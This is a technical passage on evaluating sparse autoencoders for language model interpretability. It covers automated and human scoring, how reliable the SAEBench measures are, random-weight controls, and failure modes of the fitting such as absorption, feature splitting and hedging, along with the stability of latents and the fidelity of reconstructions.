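For their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues relied mainly on human ratings, which they trusted more than any automated score. The rater, one of the authors, did not know whether each entry was a latent or a neuron. To avoid the problem with top examples, they divided each entry's range into 11 equal intervals and showed him texts from across the range. He rated each interval by how well its texts fitted his overall explanation of the entry, how specific and certain that explanation was, and whether the entry's effect on the model's output agreed with the explanation.

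One person rated 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The researchers considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median score for latents was 12, meaning he had a confident and specific explanation that also fitted the output. The median for neurons was 0, meaning he could not think of any explanation. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from one person's judgement of one very small model.

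Automated tests on many more entries supported his judgement. Using written descriptions of the entries, Claude predicted the values of latents considerably better than those of neurons. It also used the descriptions to pick which tokens an entry makes more likely, from a list in which half were correct. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This is useful evidence because Claude had written the descriptions from the input texts alone.

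### SAEBench

These studies compared a few dictionaries with the raw vector. As researchers proposed new kinds of SAE, they also needed to compare SAEs with each other, and they mostly did so by reconstruction error at a given L0. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, argued that a better reconstruction does not guarantee more readable latents. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on the middle layers of two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They scored the SAEs on eight measures:

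- Automated interpretability uses a describing model and a judge, as above.
- Sparse probing tests how well a linear probe can detect a known property, such as a text's language, from only the one, two or five most relevant latents.
- Absorption measures how often a latent for a general property stays at zero because a more specific latent is active instead.
- Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the rebuilt vector replaces the original.
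- RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact and leave others alone, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while its people still speak French.
- Unlearning tests whether suppressing some latents removes dangerous biological knowledge without harming other knowledge.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, which may have learned gender instead of profession. It tests whether removing the latents for gender makes the classifier better at telling the professions apart.
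- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether removing the latents for one profession harms only the probe for that profession.

Automated interpretability is the only measure that directly tests whether someone can describe when a latent is active. Sparse probing comes close, because a probe on a single latent can succeed only if that latent tracks the probed property fairly well. But a person has to name each property in advance, so the test covers a tiny fraction of the latents.

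For automated interpretability, GPT-4o mini describes 1,000 latents per SAE, then judges whether each is active on 14 short texts: two with the highest values, two picked with a preference for high values, and ten random ones. The score is the share of correct predictions. Scores of 0.8 to 0.9 are less impressive than they look. If a latent is inactive on all ten random texts, a judge that always answers "inactive" is right on ten of the 14 and scores 0.71, and one that recognises only two of the four active texts, with no false alarms, scores 0.86.

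The SAEs clearly outperformed MLP neurons, principal components and the raw coordinates of the residual stream on this measure. They also did better at sparse probing. Probes using the best single coordinate of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream averaged 0.65 accuracy, and probes using each SAE's best single latent were significantly more accurate. The SAEs' lead over principal components was larger when probes used five latents instead of one.

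The raw coordinates were a weak baseline, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly every coordinate and every principal component is nonzero on every token, so a test based on whether an entry is active inherently favors the sparse vector, whose entries are usually zero. The advantage is still real for someone reading the entries one at a time.

Longer dictionaries had more readable latents by the automated score, but most designs did worse on absorption and SCR as their dictionaries grew. Their latents became easier to describe individually but worse at isolating a whole concept. The Matryoshka design avoided this decline and led on several measures, despite slightly worse reconstruction.

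### Which scores are reliable?

A score can help to choose between two SAEs only if it would come out nearly the same when measured again. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin (2026), who also co-wrote SAEBench, audited six of its measures of overall quality. Chanin ran each measure five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which had about 65,000 latents. Only the random seed changed between runs, and it determines such things as which latents and texts the test samples.

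If s is the standard deviation over the five runs, two single scores must differ by at least about 3.93s for the difference to be reliable at the 95 per cent level. This factor is the product of √2, which accounts for noise in both scores, and 2.78, the critical t-value when s is estimated from only five runs. The table shows the results for some of the measures, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of SAEBench's original five.

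| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, removing 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

With TPP, an SAE would have to score almost twice the average for a single comparison to be meaningful. These thresholds apply most directly to the SAE that Chanin measured, but the noise differed by up to a factor of about two on three other SAEs.

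Because a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, Chanin also trained new SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them at many points during training. When the tests removed 500 latents, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. In two of four SAEs, SCR fell even at its standard setting of 10 latents.

He then used artificial activations whose true features he knew, so he could build a perfect SAE by hand. On SCR, it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. TPP scores at the standard setting did not correlate with how well an SAE had found the true directions. Sparse probing scores did, with rank correlations between about 0.5 and 0.9 when the property involved features that the SAE was large enough to learn. But probes on 16 latents detected single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy for almost every SAE, including ones whose directions were still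 far from the true ones, so sparse probing cannot separate good SAEs from very good ones.

Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP at all. That weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR was one of the two measures on which Karvonen and colleagues saw the clearest differences between designs. Chanin did not audit the other, absorption. Automated interpretability was fairly repeatable, but he could not check it against known features, because artificial activations come with no text to describe.

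The audit also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, to test whether benchmark scores differ reliably between similar SAEs. Of 34 scores, only seven differed between variants by more than chance could easily explain, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The automated interpretability score was not among the seven, so a small lead on it over a similar SAE is weak evidence for a new design. Latents lead neurons by much more, and different teams have found that lead with human raters and with several different judges, so noise is not a plausible explanation.

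### Readable latents from untrained models

A readable latent might reflect something the language model has learned, or just regularities in the text it processes. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by fitting an SAE to an untrained model.

Bricken and colleagues made such a model by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their trained transformer. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but removes the structure learned in training. Many latents in the shuffled model's SAE were still active on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". The researchers could not make sense of others, which were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

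In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and co-workers fitted SAEs to transformers with random weights and to trained ones, and the latents got similar automated scores. This can happen because even a random transformer turns different tokens into different vectors, and adding layer outputs to the residual stream does not erase them. An SAE can therefore recover a latent for the word "file", and a judge can easily predict when it is active. The automated score gives no extra credit for responding to something harder, such as sarcasm.

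Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own tests, using Pythia-1B before and after training. The trained model's latents had only slightly higher automated scores than the untrained model's, and both sets scored far above raw coordinates. Sparse probing separated the two models much better. The untrained model's latents did about as well as raw coordinates on this test, or worse. Part of the gap between the two sets of latents comes from the models themselves, since a probe on the whole residual stream reached 94 per cent accuracy with the trained model and 84 per cent with the untrained one.

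A high automated score is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything interesting. Sparse probing is better evidence because the properties it tests for, such as a person's profession, are harder to infer from individual words.

### SAEs with random parts

Another kind of control keeps the trained language model but restricts how parts of the SAE learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions. In the first, the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns when each latent should be active. In the second, the dictionary directions can move only a little. In the third, the encoder's reading directions stay random while the dictionary learns.

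These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 on single-latent probing, compared with 0.72. They also matched fully trained SAEs at editing facts in the model. By Chanin's thresholds, the 0.03 gap is probably real for automated interpretability but could be noise for probing on five datasets. Both gaps are small given that the restricted SAEs could not learn half of what an SAE normally learns.

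Random directions match a model's features poorly. In the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 65,536 random directions to a given feature direction would typically have an overlap of only about 0.09 with it, where 1 is a perfect match. If latents with such directions are nearly as readable as ordinary ones, readability cannot depend much on finding the right directions.

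The restricted SAEs may do so well partly because ordinary SAEs also stay close to where they start. Korznikov and colleagues checked a JumpReLU SAE after 5 and 10 per cent of training and found that most of its dictionary directions still pointed almost exactly in their random starting directions, although the reconstruction error had already levelled off.

Chanin also tested an SAE with an untrained encoder and dictionary. He set only a threshold shared by all latents, chosen so that as many were active as in the ordinary SAE. In a second control, he kept the trained encoder but shuffled the dictionary, so that each latent had another latent's direction. The table shows the scores for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, on a reduced version of the tests.

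| | Trained SAE | Shuffled dictionary | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The random SAE did clearly worse on all three. Its automated score is about what a judge would get by always answering "inactive". So learning makes latents more readable, and the restricted SAEs' results do not mean that any random code would work as well.

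Shuffling the dictionary did not change the results for automated interpretability or sparse probing, because both tests use only the latents' values, not their directions. Suppose the shuffle gives the tennis latent the direction that belonged to the Arabic script latent. The tennis latent is still active on the same texts, so it keeps its label and its score, but adding its new direction to the activation vector would push the model towards Arabic script. RAVEL detects the swap because the test involves changing the model's activations. It would not necessarily detect random directions that the encoder had learned to work with, since the restricted SAEs also did well at editing.

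The measured advantage of sparse vectors is thus that it is easier to describe when their entries are active. If latent 20,518 is active on a headline, that is better evidence that the text is about tennis than any single neuron could provide. A zero at that latent is weaker evidence that the text is not about tennis, because the usual scores hardly measure how often a latent is inactive on text that fits its label. A good label is almost no evidence that the model itself represents tennis along that latent's direction.

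## Are the entries the model's own features or products of the fitting?

Training an SAE solves for the feature directions and the feature values at the same time. If several combinations of directions and values produce the same activation vectors, a good reconstruction does not show that the SAE has found the combination the model uses. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it.

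It does not matter whether tennis is latent 20,518 in one dictionary and latent 7 in another, or whether one dictionary has a direction twice as long and values half as large. Other differences between dictionaries change what the latents mean. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and two features, along (1, 0) and (0, 1). A dictionary with the four directions (0.87, 0.5), (0.87, −0.5), (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87) can rebuild every activation vector perfectly. When feature 1 has the value 1, the first two latents each take the value 0.58, and their components along feature 2 cancel. But every direction in this dictionary is 30 degrees from the nearest feature.

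Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the problem is general. When there are more latents than features, the equations for perfect reconstruction have many solutions, and some of them contain none of the true directions. In an experiment with four known feature directions, the training loss fell almost to zero even though the learned directions differed from the known ones.

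A sparsity penalty would rule out the four-direction dictionary above, because that dictionary uses two latents for each feature when one would be enough. The case for SAEs therefore depends on the assumption that the sparsest dictionary that fits the activations contains the model's own features.

### When recovery is provable

If a feature is the only one active on some inputs, the activation vectors from those inputs all lie along its direction. They form a ray from the origin, which a sparse dictionary can rebuild with one latent. With enough data, such rays reveal the feature directions.

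In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that, under three assumptions, the true feature directions minimise the reconstruction error of an SAE that uses the same weights for reading and writing. They assume that the features are independent, that they are so rare that almost no input has more than one of them, and that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. Under these assumptions, the true directions are the only ones that minimise the error if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features.

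A language model is unlikely to meet these conditions. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can all have overlaps of zero or less with one another, so a layer with 4,096 dimensions could hold at most 8,192 such features. Individual features may well be rare, but dozens can be active on the same token.

When several features are active, even a correct dictionary can give wrong values, as in the colour example. Cui and colleagues describe a case with two features in opposite directions, at values 1.0 and 0.8, and a third perpendicular to both, at 0.5. The opposite pair nearly cancels, so the latents are 0.2, 0 and 0.5, and the feature with the highest true value gets a lower latent than the feature with the lowest.

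*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a training method that keeps adjusting the encoder's biases recovers all the features, even when they outnumber the dimensions and their directions therefore overlap. The guarantee only covers activations that follow a particular statistical model.

Even when the best solution is the right one, training may not reach it. Tang and colleagues describe an SAE with two latents and two perpendicular features that never occur together. The first latent responds to both features and rebuilds each of them as (0.5, 0.5), while the second latent is dead. Changing only the encoder or only the dictionary cannot reduce the error, although the correct solution has no error. They prove that training can get stuck in a similar way for every grouping of features onto latents that an encoder can produce. Resampling dead latents can help training escape, and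 the final loss was lower when they tried it on an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model.

### Tests with known answers

With artificial activations, researchers can count how many true directions an SAE has found. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. This test is harder than most earlier ones, whose dictionaries were typically only about twice as long as the activation vector. The researchers gave each SAE the correct number of latents and L0, two values nobody knows for a real model.

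In the first experiment, where all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had an overlap above 0.8 with any dictionary direction. With so many directions in so few dimensions, an SAE can usually find 20 wrong ones that add up to roughly the right vector.

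TopK, however, found 99.9 per cent of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its strict limit on the number of active features per input, which allows fewer alternative solutions. TopK succeeded even though the limit was inaccurate, since the true number of active features typically varied by four or five from input to input.

They then made some features much more common than others, as in real text. The most common were active on about 6 per cent of inputs and the rarest on about 3 in a million. All four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. At these rates, the most common 9 per cent of features account for nearly 60 per cent of all occurrences, and the most common 43 per cent for almost 99 per cent. An SAE can therefore rebuild typical inputs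 fairly well and still miss most of the features, so a high average score is little help to someone looking for a rare one.

Tang and colleagues ran an easier test, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, about 10 of them active at once, and 16,000 latents. They counted a feature as found if its best overlap was above 0.95. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs all found about 84 or 85 per cent of the features. BatchTopK did well here but failed almost completely in the more crowded test, so we can't conclude much about the design in general from either result.

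ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs found no features in this test, with average best overlaps of only 0.21 and 0.24. This result may exaggerate the failure, because Tang and colleagues compared the true directions with the SAEs' reading directions, which can differ from the writing directions even in a correct SAE. The researchers also tried feature anchoring, which ties some latents to known feature directions during training. It raised the share of other features found from 84.9 to 87.6 per cent for TopK and from 84.8 to 89.4 per cent for BatchTopK, but it requires knowing some of the true features in advance.

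Real features also depend on each other, and *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) includes correlations and hierarchies in its artificial data. Here too, SAEs could reconstruct the activations well without having good latents. Matching pursuit SAEs used the interference between features to improve their reconstruction without learning the true features. The better reconstructions that Vompa obtained with matching pursuit on CLIP and Qwen3-4B therefore might not reflect better latents.

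### Absorption

Sparsity can also favour the wrong dictionary when there is no superposition. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *A is for Absorption* that this happens when one feature occurs only when another does.

Let feature 1 be "starts with S" and feature 2 be the word "short". Their directions w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, and each feature has the value 1 when present. Feature 2 never occurs without feature 1, so the token "short" gives the activation vector w₁ + w₂. If the dictionary directions are d₁ = w₁ and d₂ = w₂, both latents are 1 for this token, and the L1 penalty is 2λ.

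Now move a part α of feature 1 into the direction of latent 2:

d₂ = (w₂ + αw₁) / √(1 + α²),

where the division keeps its length at 1. The same activation vector is then

w₁ + w₂ = (1 − α) d₁ + √(1 + α²) d₂.

The reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty is now

λ (1 − α + √(1 + α²)).

This is 2λ for α = 0, about 1.62λ for α = 0.5 and 1.41λ for α = 1. It falls all the way, because its slope, λ(−1 + α/√(1 + α²)), is always negative. At α = 1, latent 1 reaches zero and can go no lower. Latent 2 now writes both features:

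| Token | Latents before | Latents after |
|---|---|---|
| "sun" (feature 1 only) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "short" (both features) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

A penalty on the number of active latents leads to the same result, because "short" now needs one latent instead of two. The encoder can produce this code by having latent 1 read along w₁ − w₂, which gives 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short". Latent 1's dictionary direction is still exactly right for "starts with S", but the latent is now active on words that start with S except "short".

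This happens because the activation vectors lie along w₁ and w₁ + w₂, so the SAE learns those directions. No vector lies along w₂, because "short" always starts with S. If feature 2 sometimes occurred alone, absorption would have a drawback, because rebuilding w₂ would require a negative value for latent 1.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared in the latents for those two features but not in the other two latents.

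One test on language models used the first letters of words, because spelling provides the correct answers. In one Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6,510 is active on most tokens that start with S. But it is zero on "short", where latent 1,085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", is active instead.

Latent 1,085, which anyone would label "the word short", has a direction that overlaps by only 0.12 with that of a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the overlap for latent 6,510. But its value on "short" is about five times latent 6,510's usual value, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. To test whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers prompted it for the first letter of "short" and ablated one latent at a time. Ablating latent 1,085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the probe's direction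 from latent 1,085, ablating it had no significant effect, so the model gets the first letter of "short" from this latent.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the study on two other models. Absorption was more frequent in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. The paper's measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only tokens on which the main latent is exactly zero and a single other latent clearly takes over. The measure also covers only first letters, and only up to layer 17, because after that the model has moved the letter to the position where it writes the answer.

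Such exceptions are hard to guess from a latent's label. Someone could check latent 6,510 on dozens of words that start with S and never try "short".

### Splitting

In feature splitting, several latents divide up a property that a smaller dictionary covers with one latent. Another Gemma Scope SAE has separate latents for tokens that start with a capital L and tokens that start with a small l. Chanin and colleagues do not consider this a problem in itself, because both latents are easy to find and the distinction may be useful. Together, the two latents still detect the letter accurately, unlike in absorption.

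But an SAE can split a feature even when there is no distinction within it. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) studies this with artificial 100-dimensional activations. Each vector comes with equal probability from a cluster around μ or one around −μ, with random noise added in every dimension. Ideally, an SAE would learn two latents, one for each cluster.

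A rough calculation shows why a larger dictionary can have a lower loss. A latent that rebuilds only the centre of a cluster misses all the noise, which has an average squared length of 100. Suppose instead that the SAE has 1,000 latents, 500 for each cluster, each pointing towards the centre plus a small step in its own random direction. For a typical vector, the best of the 500 steps removes about 9 per cent of the error. Only one latent is active for each vector, as before, and if μ has length 10, the L1 penalty rises by less than 5 per cent, so the total loss still falls unless λ is very large.

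So the loss can be lower with 1,000 latents than with two, although the extra latents only describe noise. The texts for one of these latents would look coherent to a reader, since they all come from the same cluster, and the reader might then invent a reason why they differ from the texts for the other 499 latents in that cluster.

### Hedging and the choice of L0

Long dictionaries have more absorption and splitting, but short ones have an opposite problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe in *Feature Hedging*. If the dictionary has too few latents for all the features, the SAE mixes correlated features into the latents it has.

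In this example, the two features are again perpendicular and feature 2 occurs only with feature 1, but the SAE has a single latent. Feature 1 is active alone on 30 per cent of inputs, and both features are active on 10 per cent. If the latent points exactly along feature 1, it reconstructs that feature perfectly and misses feature 2, so the average squared error is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

Turning the latent's direction by an angle θ towards feature 2 makes the reconstruction worse when feature 1 is alone and better when both are active. If the latent reads and writes along the same direction, the average error is

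0.25 − 0.15 cos 2θ − 0.1 sin 2θ.

The squared error is smallest at about 17 degrees, where it is 0.07, 30 per cent lower than with the correct direction. At that angle, the latent has an overlap of 0.96 with feature 1 and 0.29 with feature 2. Squared error favours this compromise because it penalises one large error more than several small ones.

A stronger sparsity penalty does not help in this example, because the mixed latent is active on the same inputs as the correct one. It can help when the features are positively correlated but each also occurs without the other. If the features are negatively correlated, the SAE mixes in a negative amount of feature 2, and a stronger penalty does not prevent this. Adding a second latent solves the problem in these cases, but with a strict hierarchy it replaces hedging with absorption.

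To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the new latents' features, their directions should lose those parts. The researchers measured this loss and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents. It fell as the number of latents grew but was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

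They also added just one latent to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most had responded to "rel", an HTML attribute mainly used to link to style sheets. Before the addition, its direction had apparently included part of the new latent's direction.

An incorrect L0 can cause similar mixing even when the dictionary is large enough. In the toy model of *Sparse but Wrong*, 11 features are active on average, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features exactly. The one with an L0 of 18 mixed some features but still learned many of them correctly. With an L0 of 5, mixing affected every latent, and it was worst in those for common features.

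A low L0 is therefore riskier than a high one in this model, although sparser vectors are easier to read. On the first-letter task, latents in low-L0 Gemma Scope SAEs tended to be rarely wrong when active but to miss many cases, while those in high-L0 SAEs tended to miss fewer cases but be wrong more often. Researchers cannot simply set L0 to the correct value because nobody knows how many features are active in a real model.

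### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs try to prevent absorption by changing the training loss. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines nested dictionaries of increasing size, such as 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The first 128 latents must rebuild the activation vector on their own, as must the first 512, and so on. The loss is the sum of the losses at all sizes.

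Suppose latent 1, for "starts with S", is in the smallest group and latent 2, for "short", is not. On the token "short", the smallest group has to reconstruct w₁ + w₂ without latent 2. The squared error is 1 if latent 1 is active, because only w₂ is missing, and 2 if absorption has made latent 1 zero. Absorption now increases the error by 1, which can outweigh the reduction in the penalty.

This works only if the general latent is in a smaller group than the specific one. The design assumes that the latents most useful for rebuilding activations with a small dictionary are also the most general. That is plausible for "starts with S" and "short", but less so for a general property that is rare or contributes little to the activation vector. Researchers must also choose the group sizes, and they cannot determine from the model where one level of generality ends and the next begins.

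The smallest groups are short dictionaries, so hedging affects them too. In the example, the smallest group can reduce its error further by turning latent 1 a little towards w₂. Chanin and colleagues point out that absorption adds a negative amount of the specific feature to the general latent's reading direction, while hedging adds a positive amount. They therefore gave the inner groups less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 made the two effects nearly cancel, and the SAE learned almost perfect directions.

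They then trained such SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with ten random seeds for each setting. Results on most measures were best when each group had about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. One of these measures was TPP, which Chanin later found unreliable, but sparse probing also improved. A single set of weights cannot balance the two effects for every feature, because the right balance depends on how often the features occur together.

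### Do the same latents appear again?

If latents were the model's own features, SAEs of different sizes should at least agree on the features they share. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) test this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving latents from a large SAE into a smaller one. Some improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they must carry information that its incomplete dictionary lacked. Others can only replace latents that already have a similar function.

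Many latents in a large dictionary are combinations of simpler ones rather than basic units. Leask and colleagues found this by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the dictionary directions of the first. The simpler latents often resemble those from a smaller SAE. Chanin and colleagues mention an example from earlier work in which a latent for "Einstein" breaks down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The "starts with E" part looks like absorption, because a latent for one name seems to have taken over representing the first letter.

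SAEs can also differ when everything but the random starting weights is the same. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same activations from one layer of GPT-2, in the same order. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's dictionary directions had an overlap of at least 0.7 with the latent's own direction. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. About 52 per cent of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the others), and about 10 per cent were unstable (reappearing in at most 5 per cent).

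Removing the stable latents did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their being active less often. The unstable latents more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent of the stable ones. More training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

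Stability also distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one, which automated interpretability scores hardly do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, which is good evidence that stable latents reflect something the trained model has learned. It also shows that many SAE directions move away from their random starting points, at least by the end of training on this model.

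But stability does not show that a latent is correct. SAEs with the same loss can all make the same mistake, so an absorbed or hedged latent may reappear every time. The comparison of SAE designs on GPT-2 also gives reason for caution:

| SAE design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
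| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

TopK SAEs found the most true features in the artificial tests but are the least stable here. ReLU SAEs are the most stable, yet they found no features in the test by Tang and colleagues. These results do not contradict each other, because the data and measures differ, but they make it hard to use stability to decide which design best recovers the true features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs are not guaranteed to be stable either, since their latents can still differ between training runs and between values of L0.

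### Stable subspaces

The unstable latents have structure in common across SAEs, so they are not just noise. Their individual directions differ from one SAE to another, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main subspace of the unstable directions in one SAE also accounted well for those in the others. (A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can build from a given set of directions, such as a plane through the origin.)

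They reproduced this with artificial activations in 32 dimensions. Of 100 feature directions, 80 could point anywhere and the other 20 lay in the same plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The directions for the other 20 had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing, although the SAEs found a similar low-dimensional region. With 20 directions in a plane, many combinations give nearly the same vector, so there is little basis in the data for choosing one set of directions over another. A similar ambiguity could arise if the model stores a curved feature, such as the circle of weekdays, which an SAE has to cover with separate directions.

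The subspace in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. The unstable directions effectively spread over about 60 per cent of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. We can infer little about what a latent means from knowing only that it lies somewhere in a region of over 400 dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that some unstable latents may have causes other than the one in their toy model.

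A claim about a group of latents can be more reliable than a claim about any one of them. If two SAEs divide the same plane differently, they can give the same value for how much of an activation vector lies in that plane but different values for every entry.

### Does a useful description have to be unique?

Leask and colleagues reply that SAEs may still be useful despite such results, if researchers choose the size that suits their task. Many useful descriptions have equally good alternatives. For example, people describe a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue or by its hue, saturation and brightness, without treating either description as the true one.

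Some evidence supports this reply. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and got comparable scores on SAEBench. If an interpreter's work depended heavily on reproducible directions, this SAE should have done clearly better. The controls with random directions also support the reply, since their latents were almost as easy to describe as those of ordinary SAEs.

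However, the reply holds only if the reader knows what each entry means. Red, green and blue convert to hue by an exact formula, whereas a reader of latent 6,510 has only the label "starts with S". The absorbed dictionary still describes the activation vector accurately for someone who knows that latent 1,085 also encodes the letter S. Someone who doesn't know this would see a zero at latent 6,510 for "short" and wrongly conclude that the word starts with another letter. Setting latent 6,510 to zero to stop the model from using the letter would also fail for "short", because latent 1,085 would still supply it.

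The reply also cannot support claims about the model itself. Whether an SAE has one latent for both capital and small L or a separate latent for each does not show whether the model represents them as one feature or two. To check such a claim, researchers can repeat the analysis with other seeds, sizes and values of L0. If the result changes, it was probably a product of the fitting. Absorption can appear in every SAE they train, so even if the result stays the same, they still need to test it on the model, as Chanin and colleagues did when they ablated latent 1,085.

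## What does the sparse description leave out?

Even if every latent matched one of the model's own features, the sparse vector would not describe the activation vector completely. No latent captures the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ. A list of active latents can also omit how the features relate to each other, even when the reconstruction is good.

### Sparsity against fidelity

Suppose that five perpendicular features are active on a token, with values 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The squared length of the activation vector is 16 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 23. A sparse autoencoder that can use only one latent reconstructs at most 16/23 of this, or 70 per cent. With two latents it reaches 87 per cent and with three 91 per cent, so the third latent lengthens the description as much as the second but improves it less. If the training loss adds a penalty of λ for each active latent, activating one lowers the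 loss only if the feature's squared value is above λ. Weak features therefore end up in the reconstruction error, regardless of what they represent.

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. With 1,024 latents active, the SAE explained 86 per cent of the variance and had a reconstruction error of about 0.14. Few people would want to read 1,024 entries per token, but keeping only the 250 largest raised the error to about 0.37.

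### Three measures of what is missing

The most common measure is the unexplained variance,

E|h − ĥ|² / E|h − h̄|²,

where E is the average over tokens and h̄ is the average activation vector. For the three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, it was at most 35 per cent. Because variance is a squared length, the missing part could typically be √0.35, or 59 per cent, as long as the vector's distance from its average. Those SAEs date from 2024, and some later figures are better. For example, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B.

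Another measure is how much worse the model predicts text when ĥ replaces h. Researchers often convert this into the loss recovered,

(L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_original),

where L_ablated is the model's loss after they replace h with something uninformative. The score depends heavily on what they choose. Suppose the loss is 3.0 originally and 3.2 with the SAE. If replacing h with zeros gives a loss of 10, the SAE recovers 97 per cent. If replacing h with its average gives a loss of 5, the same SAE recovers only 90 per cent.

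Researchers can also trace how strongly each part of a model influences its output and measure what share of this influence passes through reconstruction errors. Shi and colleagues cite a share of 39 per cent for an 18-layer model with 10 million latents.

No formula converts one of these measures into another. For example, Vompa's TopK SAE for Qwen3-4B explained nearly all of the variance but still made the model's predictions worse.

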